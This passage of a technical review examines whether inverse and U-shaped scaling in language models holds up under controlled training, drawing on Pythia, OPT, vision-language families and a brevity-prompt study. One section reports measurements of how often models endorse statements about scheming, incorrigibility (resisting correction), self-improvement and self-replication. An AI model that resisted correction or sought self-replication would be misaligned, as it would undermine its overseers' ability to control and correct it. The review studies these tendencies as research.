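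A t-value shows how clear a trend is, not how many points the model lost. The t-values imply that token count accounts for about 90% of the variation left unexplained by the other two terms on TruthfulQA-MC2, but only 27% on Hindsight Neglect, where the decline is much less regular. The significance levels are also somewhat overstated, because the 64 scores for each task come from only eight training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run tend to be similar.

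Michaelov and Bergen found possible declines during training on three more tasks: Redefine in the two largest models, and Repetitive Algebra and Resisting Correction in the 12B model alone. Resisting Correction is the most interesting because scores on it generally rose with both size and training. The 12B model had been among the best at the task before its accuracy dropped fairly suddenly. A linear regression can't represent a rise followed by a drop, and since there was only one 12B run, the drop could be specific to that run.

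The lack of a clear trend on the remaining tasks is weak evidence against inverse scaling. On NeQA, two of the contest's model families held steady or improved up to about 7 billion parameters and then declined. Of the Pythia models, only the 12B is clearly larger than that.

### Anthropic's models at 15 checkpoints

McKenzie and colleagues also followed Anthropic's language models through training, using eight sizes from 2 million to 52 billion parameters. They used 15 checkpoints of each size, from 33.6 million to 400 billion training tokens, with the token count roughly doubling from one checkpoint to the next.

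| Task | Smaller models during training | Larger models during training |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect, NeQA, Pattern Match Suppression | Worse | Worse |
| Sig Figs | No decline reported | Worse |
| Into the Unknown | Mostly flat, with some improvement at middle sizes | Worse |
| Redefine, Memo Trap, Repetitive Algebra | Better | Better, then worse |
| Prompt Injection | Better | Better, then worse |
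| Resisting Correction | Mostly worse, then better | At 52B, worse, then better, then worse again |
| Modus Tollens | Several flips | Several flips |

Performance on Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression got worse with training in both Pythia and the Anthropic models. This is good evidence that the effect is real, since two organisations trained the models independently. The two studies' results differ on Memo Trap, but that may only be because Michaelov and Bergen's first checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens, too late to show an early improvement.

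McKenzie and colleagues report a decline on NeQA at every model size, while Michaelov and Bergen read the same results as showing a decline only at 13B and 52B. With 300 questions and near-chance scores, a slight slope in a small model is hard to distinguish from noise.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the repeated reversals on Modus Tollens occur because the correct answer is always "Yes", so a small shift in a model's preference between "Yes" and "No" can change most of its score.

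The timing on two other tasks points to a more substantive cause. Accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression dropped sharply at around 1 billion tokens in every model except the smallest, where it dropped later. At about the same point, most models' accuracy on Resisting Correction jumped. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models formed induction heads at about 2.5 billion tokens. These attention heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will follow again. They should help a model copy a sentence exactly, as Resisting Correction requires, and hinder it when it has to break a pattern, as in Pattern Match Suppression. McKenzie and colleagues make the connection to Pattern Match Suppression themselves, but the connection to Resisting Correction is only a guess from the timing.

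### What can bend the curve of a single run

Within one run, the number of parameters N and the recipe indicator R never change, so both become part of the constant in the earlier equation. At checkpoint t, the score is roughly

$$y_t = a' + c\log D_t + g\,\eta_t + h\,x_t + e_t$$

Here D is the number of tokens so far, η is the current learning rate, x describes the text in the latest batches and e is random error. A reversal can come from any of these terms. It can also come from a change in c, the effect of tokens, during the run, and this is the cause researchers usually want to know about.

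The learning rate is the hardest factor to rule out, because it falls for almost the whole run while the token count rises. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve and is at about 90% of its peak after 64 billion tokens and 15% or less after 256 billion. A decline in score that begins before 64 billion tokens is therefore unlikely to come from the decay. In the OLMo 2 experiment described earlier, lowering the learning rate to zero raised the average score by more than 4 points, so a late decay would probably help on most tests. But it could speed up the decline on a task like Memo Trap, where a better memory for famous phrases lowers the score.

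Data order is easier to check in Pythia, because models of every size would train on an unusual stretch of text at the same update. Such a stretch couldn't by itself explain the 12B model's drop on Resisting Correction, because the smaller models trained on it too. But if scores reversed at the same token count in every size, a researcher would need another run with the text in a different order to tell whether the order or the amount of text was responsible.

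A reversal within one run shows that training on more tokens can make a model worse at something, but not that a larger model with the same training would be worse.

### Larger models and human reading times

Psychologists who study reading have a well-documented example in which size and token count both matter. They use language models to estimate how surprising each word is to a reader. A word's surprisal is

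$$s = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People generally read high-surprisal words more slowly. To test a language model, researchers predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then measure how much the prediction improves when they add the model's surprisal.

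*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit (2022)* found that the smallest model in each of three families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, fitted reading times best, although one might expect better language models to give better predictions. The paper could not determine how much the amount of training text mattered. OPT models, trained on about 180 billion tokens, fitted better than GPT-2 models of similar size, which were trained on an estimated 15 billion. But GPT-Neo, trained on 247 billion, did no better than OPT.

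Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, repeated the test with Pythia's checkpoints. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories at their own pace and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. Most of the models fitted these data best after 1,000 training updates, or about 2 billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By 300 billion tokens, every increase in size made the fit worse.

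Oh and Schuler conclude that the large amount of training data is mainly responsible, but it may be more accurate to describe an interaction between training data and model size. Extra parameters did no harm when models had trained on only 2 billion tokens, and further training did more harm to larger models. The poor fit of the largest finished models therefore depends on both their size and the additional training.

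They then trained eight more models, none larger than Pythia's 70M, on the same batches for 10,000 updates, or about 21 billion tokens. The fit improved with size up to a model with two layers and a width of 192, then got worse. The fit therefore followed an inverted U with size even though the token count and text were fixed. Each size was trained only once, but the fit continues to worsen with size in Pythia's larger models.

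Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, traced the worsening mainly to rare words. They tested four model families on four collections of reading times, dividing the words into five groups by frequency. The effect of size was strongest for the rarest fifth of words. Large models predict these words much better than people do, so reading times estimated from the models' predictions are too short.

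Results from Pythia's checkpoints fit this explanation. Surprisal hardly differed between sizes for the first 1,000 updates. From update 2,000, the larger models had lower surprisal, and by the end of training the gap was greatest on the rarest words. Oh and colleagues also cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, which raised the larger models' surprisal more than the smaller models'. For example, a large model might predict an unusual surname from a mention several sentences earlier, while a human reader still slows down at it.

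*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best (2026)* proposes a related explanation, using ten Pythia sizes. On this view, reading times depend on how common short word sequences are, and a language model fits them best when its predictions most resemble those frequencies. Beyond that point, further training and extra parameters both reduce the resemblance.

As the models grow, they imitate human readers less well because they get better at predicting text, not because they lose an ability. Size can therefore reverse a trend even when the recipe stays the same.

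### Reversals in OPT models up to 175 billion parameters

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, looked for reversals in much larger models. They compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Meta trained all sizes on the same data for 300 billion tokens, although batch sizes differed.

Xia and colleagues struggled to find text that large models predict worse than small ones do. They first tried replacing words with random ones, then using wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but larger models predicted even these better. They eventually generated suitable text by subtracting the 30B model's probabilities from the 125M model's at each token. The results were grammatical but strange, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great."

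Larger models predicted this text worse, including intermediate sizes not used to generate it. GPT-Neo models, which had different training data, showed the same trend. During training, each of the larger OPT models followed an inverted U, first getting better at predicting the text and then getting worse, while the 125M model stayed in the improving stage. Since Xia and colleagues designed the text to favour small models, the result does not show how common such reversals are, and a decline in predicting nonsense would matter to few users.

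They also found the opposite pattern in ordinary text. Some tokens became harder for the 1.3B model to predict after the first 10% of its training. Larger models also got worse at predicting these tokens, but then recovered. This is the closest controlled parallel to U-shaped scaling, but it concerns individual tokens rather than task performance.

### AI-risk statements at matched compute

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested behaviours closer to the concerns of safety research. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The datasets were CommonPile, which contains only openly licensed or public-domain text; DCLM Baseline, which is filtered web text; and Nemotron-CC, which mixes web text with synthetically reworded text. At each budget, they trained models of several sizes and kept the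 best-performing one, so their results show the effect of increasing compute when model size is chosen optimally, not the effect of adding parameters at a fixed token count.

The risk tests came from 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had written with the help of language models. Held and colleagues grouped the sets into five clusters and measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky answers. As compute increased, models gave higher probabilities to risky answers about self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but not to those about scheming or incorrigibility (resistance to correction by people). The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

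| Training data | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

These results are mildly reassuring about pretraining at this scale, but the largest budget is only about 1/200 of what Pythia's 12B model used, and even the steepest slope amounts to less than 1 percentage point over the whole range. Models this small are also unlikely to have the kind of plans that people worry about, so their answers mostly reflect which statements they rate as plausible. Held and colleagues summarised each trend with a single slope, which can't show a reversal, and left the effect of post-training for future work.

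The choice of data matters. Incorrigibility was almost flat with CommonPile but fell with Nemotron-CC, and the three clusters that increased rose much faster with the two web-based datasets.

Held and colleagues also compared how quickly models improve on different kinds of text, using the ratio

$$G(F) = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

F is compute, G is the error on one kind of text divided by the error on another, and γ sets G's starting level. If Δβ is −0.05, for example, G falls by 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. Among varieties of written English, the relative gap in error between Canadian and American text narrowed as compute grew, while the gaps between American text and both Nigerian and Sri Lankan text widened.

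They then varied size and token count separately. Adding parameters at a fixed token count changed the gaps between varieties, but adding tokens to a 40M model improved all the varieties together and left the gaps almost unchanged. This complicates the reading-time results, where Oh and Schuler plotted fit against how well each model predicted text and found that models of different sizes lay on one continuous curve. Size and tokens may be interchangeable for some behaviours but not others, so a reversal that appears as one model trains longer may not appear as models get larger.

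### How far seeds can move a curve

Models trained with the same recipe can still differ by chance. PolyPythias consists of ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run had different starting weights and a different arrangement of the training text, and everything else stayed the same. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across runs of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden loss spikes during training.

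Both outliers were 410M models, the largest size tested, so two of the ten runs at that size were atypical. A family that happened to include one of them could have a false kink at 410M.

Two runs can also have similar scores while giving different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If kappa were also 0.5 on NeQA, which has two options per question, two seeds would agree on about 75% of its 300 questions and differ on the other 75 questions. Their scores would then typically differ by about 3 percentage points. PaLM's 11-point recovery on NeQA is much larger than that difference, but many smaller bends in published curves are not.

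The extra seeds also confirm one reversal. Between 10,000 and 100,000 updates, or roughly 20 to 210 billion tokens, accuracy fell in every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. The order of the training text differed between runs, so it can't be the cause. Van der Wal and colleagues point to earlier research on "saturation", according to which such declines occur because a small model's representations are too narrow for the output it has to produce. But all the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, so the extra seeds can't rule out the schedule as a contributor. On Michaelov and Bergen's five tasks, by contrast, extra training harmed the large models most.

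Seeds can matter far more when a model either learns a skill or fails to. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with hundreds of seeds, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, successes and failures. Performance improved steadily with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others, depending on which cluster each run fell into.

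Averaging over seeds may not remove a false reversal. If a share p of runs succeeds with an average score of s, and the rest score zero, the overall average is ps. The percentages below are invented.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed (p) | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Average score of successful runs (s) | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Average score of all runs | 42 | 32 | 72 |

Zhao and colleagues found that average performance on a counting task followed a U-shape as model size increased, even though the successful runs improved with each increase in size. Chance has even more influence when there is only one run per size. If success were a coin toss at each of three sizes, a quarter of model families would show a U or an inverted U even though size had no effect.

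They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. With 10% MMLU data, the 0.5B runs split into a group that scored near zero, because they failed to answer in the required format, and a group that scored at or above chance. The 1.5B runs all scored around or above chance, as did the 0.5B runs with more than 20% MMLU data. The split also appeared in the loss, so it did not come only from scoring answers as right or wrong.

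Changing the data therefore had a similar effect on the small model to the one extra size had on the large model. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun full pretraining, and this evidence does not establish that scores on the prize tasks form two clusters. But a steep fall or rise in one model's score is weaker evidence of a size effect if the task has an all-or-nothing element, such as an answer format.

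### Small changes in the test

Even when models share a recipe, a curve can depend on how researchers test them. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that 18 of them, the 39% mentioned earlier, improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. They classified the other 28 as inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless or "breakthrough" (a sudden improvement). Reversals belong to the nonmonotonic group, so they make up only part of the remaining 61%.

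They then compared that study with DataDecide on the ten tasks the two shared. On three tasks, the trends differed noticeably, even though the comparison included models trained on some of the same corpora. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance reversed in the earlier study but improved smoothly in DataDecide. The cause is uncertain because the earlier study gave the models fewer answer choices, and the architectures and question formats also differed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, DataDecide's models showed no trend, apparently because their range of loss was too narrow. The trend was visible over the earlier study's wider range.

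The choice of horizontal axis can also matter. When Lourie and colleagues plotted models' results on a question-answering test against loss on web text, one training corpus appeared to give better results than another. When they plotted the same results against loss on computer code, the order reversed.

### Which reversals hold under control

The evidence is uneven. Controlled runs support several declines, but there is much less evidence about the recoveries that make a curve U-shaped.

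| Claim | Result when models share a recipe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do worse on Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap, Pattern Match Suppression and TruthfulQA | Found in Pythia, up to 12B | Holds, with one run per size |
| Fit to reading times improves and then worsens with size | Found in Pythia and smaller models | Holds, with one run per size |
| Accuracy falls late in training in very small models | Found across ten seeds per size | Holds |
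| Resisting Correction gets worse late in training | Found in Pythia 12B and Anthropic's 52B model | Likely, but not repeated with new seeds |
| Larger models do worse on the other prize tasks in Pythia | No clear trend | Unsettled, because most Pythia models are too small |
| CommonsenseQA performance reverses | Found in one controlled study but not another | Does not hold across set-ups |
| Performance on prize tasks recovers in very large models | Found in PaLM at a fixed token count | Not tested in an open controlled suite |
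| Post-training reverses a trend across sizes | Pythia has no post-trained models | Not tested in these runs |
| Scheming answers become more likely in large models | Flat up to 10²⁰ operations | Not tested at larger scales |

Testing the recoveries properly would take a lot of compute. Training PaLM's largest model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100 times as many as Pythia's 12B model, and a controlled suite would also need several other sizes. Repeating only the largest run with three seeds would take about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

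## Small models beating large ones in several families at once

When larger models in one family score worse than smaller ones, the cause may be an odd recipe or an unlucky run, so researchers often check whether other families show the same reversal. If it appears in several families whose developers worked independently, the cause is probably something the families have in common, such as an effect of size or a feature of the task, because quirks in separate recipes are unlikely to have caused a reversal on the same task. The Inverse Scaling Prize relied on this reasoning when it tested entries on private models.

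Whether the families' quirks are independent matters a great deal. Suppose one family in ten has a recipe quirk that makes its larger model worse at some task. If three developers' recipes are independent, the chance that all three families show the reversal is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three took that part of the recipe from the same source, the chance is one in ten.

### 375 cases in four vision-language families

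A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. It usually combines a language model with a vision encoder, which converts images into inputs for the language model. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of these models on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. The models were six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, eight of Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3.5, three of Gemma 3 and two of Ai2's Molmo 2.

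They split the benchmarks into subtasks, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles, and compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask with at least 20 questions. For each comparison they calculated

$$\text{Net} = S - L$$

S is the number of questions that only the smaller model answers correctly, L is the number that only the larger one does, and Net is S minus L. On 150 jigsaw questions, for example, only Qwen3-VL's 4B model was right on 45, and only the 30B mixture-of-experts model was right on 9. Net is therefore 36, and the smaller model's accuracy is 24 points higher (36/150). Saxena and colleagues count a comparison as inverse scaling if Net is at least 5.

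| Family | Cases | Comparisons | Rate | Cases with dense models only | Cases between smallest and largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 122 | 3,330 | 3.7% | 43 | 4 of 222 |
| InternVL3.5 | 207 | 6,216 | 3.3% | 104 | 0 of 222 |
| Gemma 3 | 26 | 666 | 3.9% | 26 | 5 of 222 |
| Molmo 2 | 20 | 222 | 9.0% | 20 | Only one pair |
| Total | 375 | 10,434 | 3.6% | 193 | 9 of 666 |

The cases involve 4,342 different questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Thirteen subtasks have cases in at least three families, and eight still do when mixture-of-experts models are left out. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of all comparisons.

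The smallest model beat the largest by the required margin in only 9 of 666 comparisons, so most cases are dips or bumps partway along a curve rather than declines that continue as models grow. One exception is a set of 71 basic economics questions, where Gemma 3's accuracy fell by 15.5 points from 4B to 12B and by another 23.9 from 12B to 27B.

### Which cases survive correction

A Net of 5 is easy to reach by luck. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, the smaller one will have a Net of at least 5 about 16% of the time. Nearly half the cases, 183 of 375, have a Net between 5 and 7.

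Saxena and colleagues tested whether each smaller model's advantage was larger than chance would explain. Before correction for the number of tests, 133 cases were significant. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 10,434 comparisons to limit the expected share of false findings among the significant results to 5%, which left 16 cases. The same test in the other direction found 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model was significantly better.

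Repeating the calculation with the published counts for each case identifies the 16.

| Family | Subtask | Larger model | Smaller models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Autonomous driving | 235B (22B active) | 8B, 30B (3B active), 32B |
| Qwen3-VL | Jigsaw | 30B (3B active) | 4B |
| Qwen3-VL | Jigsaw | 32B | 4B |
| Qwen3-VL | Multi-view reasoning | 32B | 2B, 8B |
| InternVL3.5 | Forensic detection | 30B (3B active) | 2B, 4B, 8B, 14B |
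| InternVL3.5 | Cross-image matching | 30B (3B active) | 14B |
| InternVL3.5 | Recognising celebrities | 14B | 8B |
| Gemma 3 | Basic economic principles | 27B | 4B |
| Gemma 3 | Particle motion and energy | 27B | 12B |
| Molmo 2 | Jigsaw | 8B | 4B |

The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model in nine of the 16 cases. Jigsaw is the only subtask with a surviving case in more than one family.

Some of the smaller models that win may be guessing. Multi-view reasoning asks whether a camera moved left or right between two frames. When Saxena and colleagues reran it, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 51.9%, about what guessing would give, while the 32B model scored 24.1%. The larger model apparently detects something about the movement but gets the direction backwards, perhaps because objects shift the opposite way to the camera. In forensic detection, the model has to find the one real photograph among four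 images. InternVL's 2B model scored 23.5%, against 25% for guessing, and the 30B model scored 2.3%. The larger models do fail these tasks, but that isn't evidence that the smaller ones can do them. On Jigsaw, however, the 4B Qwen model scored 84.0% with two options to choose from, so it can do that task.

The first premise also requires families to agree more often than they would by chance. Qwen3-VL has cases on 54 of the 222 eligible subtasks, InternVL3.5 on 76, Gemma 3 on 21 and Molmo 2 on 20. If these cases occurred independently across families, about four subtasks would have cases in three or more families, but Saxena and colleagues found 13. However, some benchmarks produce more cases than others in most families, partly because their subtasks have more questions. Calculating separately for each benchmark raises the expected number to between seven and eight. BLINK, a visual perception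 benchmark, accounts for five of the 13, compared with 4.4 expected by chance. The families therefore agree more than chance predicts, but only modestly.

### Choosing problems by their outcome

Researchers who search thousands of comparisons and report the largest gaps will overstate those gaps, because the selected results tend to be ones where luck added to any real effect. That luck does not repeat on a retest, so the average gap shrinks, which is called regression to the mean.

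On 29 mechanics of materials questions from one part of the MMMU benchmark, InternVL's 38B model scored 62.1% and its 241B model scored 27.6%. But on the benchmark's test set, which has 364 questions on the subject, no pair of InternVL models qualifies as a case of a smaller model beating a larger one. By contrast, when Saxena and colleagues reran six of their strongest cases, with the answer options in their original order and rearranged, the smaller model stayed ahead in all 17 runs. The strong cases are therefore repeatable, though the weaker ones may not be.

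Selection is a bigger problem in Hakim (2026), *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, which tests 31 models on 1,485 problems from five text benchmarks. For each problem, Hakim compared the average accuracy of small models (up to 10 billion parameters) with that of large models (at least 70 billion). Hakim then selected the problems on which the small models did better, by any margin according to the main text and by more than 5 points according to an appendix. The small models led by an average of 28.4 points on these 115 problems, which were 7.7% of the total.

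The study kept only problems where the small models led by more than 5 points, so all 115 gaps had to favour them. Hakim nevertheless treats this as a sign of systematic decline with size. The selection rule also inflates the average gap. The study's model list contains 19 small models and only four large ones, although the text gives 10 and 11. If all 23 listed models had the same 80% chance of solving every problem, the selected problems would still show an average lead of about 23 points for the small models. Some of the reported 28.4-point lead may be real, but we can't tell how much from this average. A fairer estimate would use some models to choose the problems and different ones to measure the gap.

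The two groups also differ in more than size. All four models listed in the large group are Llamas: Llama 3 70B (base and instruction-tuned), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The small group mixes Llama models with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and others. The comparison within Llama pools everything from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, including two 4B Minitron models, so data, post-training and pruning vary along with size.

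Hakim reports that Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral all show inverse scaling on every benchmark. But the listed Qwen models stop at 32B, the Mistral models at 24B and the open Gemma models at 9B. Only Llama has models in both the small and large groups, so the gap between the groups cannot have been replicated within the other three families.

The Qwen2.5 results are the most interesting, because all five models are instruction-tuned members of one generation. On the chosen problems, the models from 0.5B to 7B scored between 62% and 83%, while the 32B model scored 40%. If Hakim applied the stated size limits, the 32B model was not used to choose the problems, so selection can't directly explain its low score. Selection may still have inflated the scores of the smaller Qwen models, which were used to choose them.

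### Whether long answers come from size or post-training

Hakim attributes this to large models writing too much and introducing errors as they do. On the chosen problems, their answers averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for small models. To test the explanation, Hakim gave three small and four large models the same problems with instructions to be brief, such as solving a mathematics problem in under 50 words. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points.

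| Benchmark | Chosen problems | Small models' lead with the ordinary prompt | Lead with the brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The brief prompt changes the results and puts the large models ahead on two benchmarks, but those benchmarks contributed only 24 problems between them. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-STEM, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA), the brief prompt also includes an instruction to give the letter of the answer, which the ordinary prompt lacks. The scoring program marks any response without a letter wrong, so a large model that explained the right answer in words could fail under the ordinary prompt and pass under the brief one. This doesn't affect GSM8K, whose answers are numbers, but its reversal depends on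 13 problems.

Regression to the mean would also shrink the gap under almost any new prompt. Hakim chose the large models for this experiment partly because they seemed especially prone to overlong answers, and acknowledges that the measured improvement is an upper bound. A third prompt that changed the wording without limiting length would have shown how much of the improvement came from brevity.

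Even if long answers do cause the errors, the length may come from post-training. Hakim suggests RLHF as a plausible origin, because human raters tend to reward thoroughness and larger models may be better at providing it. That would be an interaction between size and post-training if developers post-trained every size alike, and confounding if they post-trained the large models more. Hakim does not test this explanation separately, but says that the difference in length is greater among instruction-tuned models than among base models, which fits either possibility.

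Testing whether a reward for length makes larger models write longer answers would require giving base models of several sizes the same post-training, once with a penalty for length and once without. If the larger models wrote longer answers only without the penalty, the reward for length would be the likely cause. A base model may run on simply because it hasn't learned where an answer should end, so comparing the lengths of base models' answers would be less informative.

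### How independent the families are

Gemma 3 has a separate origin, but the other three vision-language families seem to share their language models. Every InternVL model in Saxena and colleagues' study starts from a Qwen3 language model (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *InternVL3.5*). Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Molmo2*) also built their 4B and 8B models on Qwen3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL belongs to the same line.

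On the jigsaw questions, the 4B model beats the 8B model in all three related families, by 12.7 points in Qwen3-VL, 4.0 in InternVL3.5 and 20.7 in Molmo 2. If something in the training of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B caused the difference, the other two families could have inherited it. The same pattern appears at larger sizes. On multi-view reasoning, InternVL's 38B model, which starts from Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-VL 32B both do worse than the 8B and 30B models in their own families.

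Gemma 3 has no cases on eight of the 13 recurring subtasks. It has cases on the other five, but the highest Net among them is 13 and none survives the full correction, so the most independent evidence of replication, which comes from Gemma 3, is also some of the weakest.

A shared language model can't explain every win by a smaller model. Molmo 2's 4B model beats its 8B model on eight BLINK subtasks, but jigsaw is the only one where the 4B models of both related families also win by the required margin. Because the families share language models, the three jigsaw results may amount to one observation about Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with different vision training added on top. The shared parts also leave open whether size or recipe is responsible.

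Developers who don't use each other's models may still follow similar practices. The companies behind Gemma 3 and Qwen3 both distil small models, though in different ways. The largest model in both the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families is a mixture-of-experts model. Training on the same data can also give models the same faults. Clark and colleagues note that the strongest open video models whose developers disclose their training data rely on synthetic data from proprietary models, which amounts to distillation from them. Two developers could therefore pass on the same teacher's errors without using each other's work.

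A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let σ be the typical size of the recipe's contribution to the gap between a small and a large model, and let ρ be the correlation of that contribution between families. If the contributions average out to zero in the long run, the standard error they add to an average over F families is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{F}}$$

If the confounders' contribution to the gap between large and small models has a standard deviation of σ = 10 points in each family, the standard error of the average over four independent families is 5 points. If the contributions have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between families, the error is 7.9 points, and adding families cannot bring it below 7.1. If most developers give their large models the same kind of advantage, the contributions do not average out to zero, however many families are added.

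### When agreement does count

Supporters of the argument can reply that agreement between families is better evidence when their recipes differ in opposite directions. The larger model's performance minus the smaller model's can be written as b + r, where b is the effect of size and r is the effect of the recipe. Suppose r favours the larger model in one family and the smaller model in another, but the larger model does worse in both. In the first family, b + r is negative although r is positive, so b must be negative, which means that greater size hurts performance in that family.

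The first family is enough to support that conclusion. One well-chosen family can be more informative than several similar ones if researchers know whether the recipe raises or lowers the score on that task.

The vision encoders come close to such a case. Two of the four families change encoder between sizes, and 104 of the 375 cases compare models with different encoders. In the 50 of these that come from InternVL3.5, the larger model's encoder has 5.5 billion parameters and the smaller model's has 0.3 billion. If a bigger encoder helps, as one would expect, the difference in encoders cannot explain why the larger model loses. But the bigger encoder may not help, because the developers trained the encoder and language model jointly and the larger combination may have been harder to train well. Restricting the analysis to pairs with the same type of encoder leaves 10 of the 13 recurring subtasks.

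Even those pairs can differ in recipe. The Gemma 3 models, for instance, share one frozen encoder, but Google trained their language models on different numbers of tokens. Saxena and colleagues state that they have not shown an effect of parameter count alone, and call for a study that trains several sizes with one fully open recipe.

Results from several families would be more useful if researchers compared where the reversal occurs as well as whether it occurs.

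| Explanation | Pattern to expect across families |
|---|---|
| Size | The reversal comes at a similar size in families with unrelated recipes, including some whose recipes favour the larger model |
| A shared habit | The reversal comes wherever the habit starts or stops, whatever the size, and families without the habit don't show it |
| A shared language model | Families built on the same models reverse at the same one, and unrelated families do not |
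| The prompt or scoring | The reversal changes or disappears with a different prompt or answer format |
| Chance and selection | The reversal disappears on new questions or in new training runs |

Multi-view reasoning is the only subtask where a smaller model beats a larger one in all four families, and it does not fit the size explanation well. The larger model that loses by the widest margin is the 4B in InternVL3.5, the 8B in Molmo 2, the 27B in Gemma 3 and the 32B in Qwen3-VL. A size effect could start at different points in different families, but the explanation would then predict very little, because it would allow a reversal anywhere between 4B and 32B.

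The jigsaw result can already be partly tested, because Clark and colleagues also released a 7B version of Molmo 2 that uses an OLMo language model instead of Qwen3. If this model does as badly on the jigsaw questions as the Qwen-based 8B model, a fault specific to Qwen3-8B becomes a less likely explanation, whereas size becomes less likely if it does as well as the 4B model.

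## Correcting for recipe without retraining

Training every size with one recipe would settle most disputed reversals, but outside researchers can't afford to train models as large as PaLM 540B, so they have to work with existing models. They can give all of these models the same further training, fit a statistical model that allows for differences between families, use what developers publish about their recipes, or measure a recipe's effect on small models and subtract it from large ones. Most of these corrections handle differences between families better than differences between sizes within a family, which is a serious limitation because a reversal is a pattern within a family.

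### Giving every model the same further training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, study a recipe difference they call training on the test task. Developers do this when they use knowledge of how people will evaluate a model to decide how to train it, for example by adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing a data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. The model need not have seen any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but developers do it to different degrees, which makes their models hard to compare.

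They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the general-knowledge test MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so they split the models at November of that year and fitted

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta R + A_0 + e$$

A is accuracy, A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pretraining compute and e is random error. R is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The equation assumes that an older model's accuracy stays at A₀ until log C reaches the threshold c_e, then rises linearly with log C. θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy over older models with the same compute.

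They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives each gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
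| Older models with and without added task training | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows test the method on a gap with a known cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models, then removed it by fine-tuning both groups.

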